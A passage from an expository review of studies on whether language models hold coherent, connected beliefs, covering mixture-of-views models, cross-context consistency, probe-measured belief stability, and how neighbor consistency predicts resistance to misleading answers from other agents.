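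The degree of belief also depends partly on the conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five separate times, then collected several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's estimates for a case came from differences in the reasoning it had written. This favors indexing beliefs by context, because the same model can reach different beliefs in different conversations.

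The test does not cover implications between questions. Each case has its own z, which the formula does not connect to any other case's z. The cases are also logically unrelated, since whether one patient has kidney disease implies nothing about the next. If "Marta is Ida's mother" and "Ida is Marta's child" were two cases, a model could have a z of 0.95 for the first and 0.05 for the second, and the formula would fit perfectly as long as the 16 responses to each agreed. The experiment also tested judgment more than knowledge stored in training, because the prompt included the facts of each case.

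Researchers could extend the method to implications by asking 16 kinds of question about each of several linked statements and requiring the hidden numbers to obey the rules of probability. If Ida was born in Bergen, she was born in Norway, so the z for Norway would have to be at least as high as the z for Bergen. If predictions stayed as accurate under these rules, that would be direct evidence for one coherent graph. If accuracy fell sharply but recovered when each language or context had its own numbers, that would favor several graphs.

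### A model as a mixture of views

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, do treat a model as having connected beliefs, though as an assumption. In their account, a model is a mixture of views, each of which makes every basic fact true or false and has some probability. Suppose a model has three views about Ida:

| View | Birthplace | Country | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
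| A | Bergen | Norway | 0.7 |
| B | Oslo | Norway | 0.2 |
| C | Stockholm | Sweden | 0.1 |

Each view is consistent, but answers drawn from different views can contradict each other. "Born in Norway" has a probability of 0.9. The views work like repairs with probabilities attached, so they give the most complete probabilistic version of the graph.

Wu and colleagues define the probability that a statement f implies a statement g as one minus the total probability of the views in which f is true and g is false. Here, "born in Norway" implies "born in Bergen" with probability 0.8, since only in view B is the first true and the second false. The measure has the same weakness as the φ score of Pres and colleagues, because it is close to 1 whenever f is rarely true. For example, "born in Sweden" implies "born in Bergen" with probability 0.9, although no view contains both.

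The team found it impractical to estimate the views directly, so they instead put a neutral sentence before each question and checked whether the answers changed. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they added that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. Their measure, cross-contextual consistency (C3), is one minus the distance between the answer distributions with and without these sentences.

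Across 16 models and six benchmarks, answers with a higher C3 were more likely to be correct. On SimpleQA, a random correct answer had a higher C3 than a random incorrect one 82.3% of the time. The figure was 79.2% for agreement between repeated answers, 77.3% for agreement between paraphrases and 49.0% for the models' stated confidence. How well C3 separates correct from incorrect answers depends heavily on the task, and on a set of high-school statistics questions its figure was only 59.7%.

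C3 doesn't show that the views exist. It compares the original answers with an average over all the added sentences, so it can miss answers that change with context, which is what several views would produce. Suppose a model answers "Bergen" half the time and "Oslo" half the time. If half of the added sentences always lead to "Bergen" and the other half to "Oslo", the average is still an even split and C3 is perfect, although the context completely determines the answer. The results support using stability across contexts as a sign of reliability, but they are compatible with a graph with probabilities, several graphs or no graph.

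### How beliefs support one another

If a model's beliefs form a graph, some should be firmer than others because of the beliefs around them. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) measured this for 12 open models from 2024 and 2025. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but if it also rates "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, its belief about Oslo is more fragile.

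They trained probes to sort statements about cities, medicines and word meanings into true, false and neither, based on the models' hidden states. For each statement P that a model treats as true, they probed the sentence "Given x, P" for every other statement x that the model does not reject. The stability of P is the share of statements x that leave P above the threshold for belief. If 8 out of 10 do, its stability is 0.8. Average stability for the typical model was 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for word meanings and 0.71 for medicines.

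Dies and colleagues also used the probes to test coherence. For each pair, they checked whether nine probabilities (true, false and neither for P, for x, and for "Given x, P") could all come from one set of probabilities. In every model and domain, at most 0.21% of pairs passed exactly, but most came close. The typical adjustment needed to make the nine numbers coherent was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for word meanings.

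These figures suggest a graph with probabilities that is slightly off almost everywhere, though they may overstate the models' coherence. The adjustment is a root mean square over nine numbers, so a value of 0.062 could also mean that one number is wrong by about 0.19 and the other eight are fine. The team trained the probes for "Given x, P" on labels that follow a particular logic of conditional statements, and this may account for some of the coherence. The check also compares only two statements at a time, so it would miss a contradiction like the one about magpies.

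To test whether stability matters for behavior, Dies and colleagues paired statements that a model supported about equally but that differed in stability, then had a simulated user disagree with the model three times. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and domain (83.3%), the model's confidence moved more, on average, for the less stable statements. Most of these differences were uncertain on their own: only 11 of the 36 were clearly above zero, and one was clearly below. Still, how a belief fits with others seems to provide some information beyond how strongly the model holds it, as one would expect if the beliefs were connected.

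Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found a larger effect using only models' answers. They collected 2,000 facts and wrote about eight related questions, or neighbors, for each, covering background facts, implications and associated topics. A fact's neighbor consistency is the share of correct answers to the main question multiplied by the geometric mean of the same share for each neighbor. If a model always gets the main question right but answers two neighbors correctly 90% and 40% of the time, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. If the model never gets one of the neighbors right, the score is zero.

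Giving the same answer every time is weak evidence that a model has a settled belief. In one experiment, a Qwen 3 model with 30 billion parameters answered each of 995 questions correctly in all 30 attempts, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% when misleading context was added. For example, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis when other agents in the conversation agreed on that name.

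The main tests used four models and compared the 35% of these reliably answered facts with the highest neighbor consistency to the 35% with the lowest. With one piece of interference from other agents, accuracy fell by the following number of percentage points:

| Model | High neighbor consistency | Low neighbor consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 30B, with reasoning | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 16.0 | 25.7 |
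| Qwen 3 30B | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7 | 28.3 |

Facts with well-known neighbors were more resistant in every model. The difference between the two groups did not shrink consistently as Qwen 2.5 models grew from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Despite its name, neighbor consistency measures whether related answers are correct, not directly whether they fit together, so a model with a false but perfectly coherent set of answers about Viana would score zero. The result may partly mean that models are harder to mislead about subjects they know well.

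A model that changes its answer under pressure from other agents may still hold its original belief. When Xu and colleagues asked the non-reasoning Qwen 3 model to reconsider its reply, the drop in accuracy for facts with low neighbor consistency shrank from 28.8 to 16.0 points. The model could still give many of the correct answers in the same conversation, and its first reply had reflected the social pressure. This favors indexing answers by context over treating each changed answer as a change in one underlying graph. The difference between facts with low and high neighbor consistency suggests that such indexing matters least for subjects the model knows well, so a single graph may be adequate for those subjects even if it fails for obscure ones.
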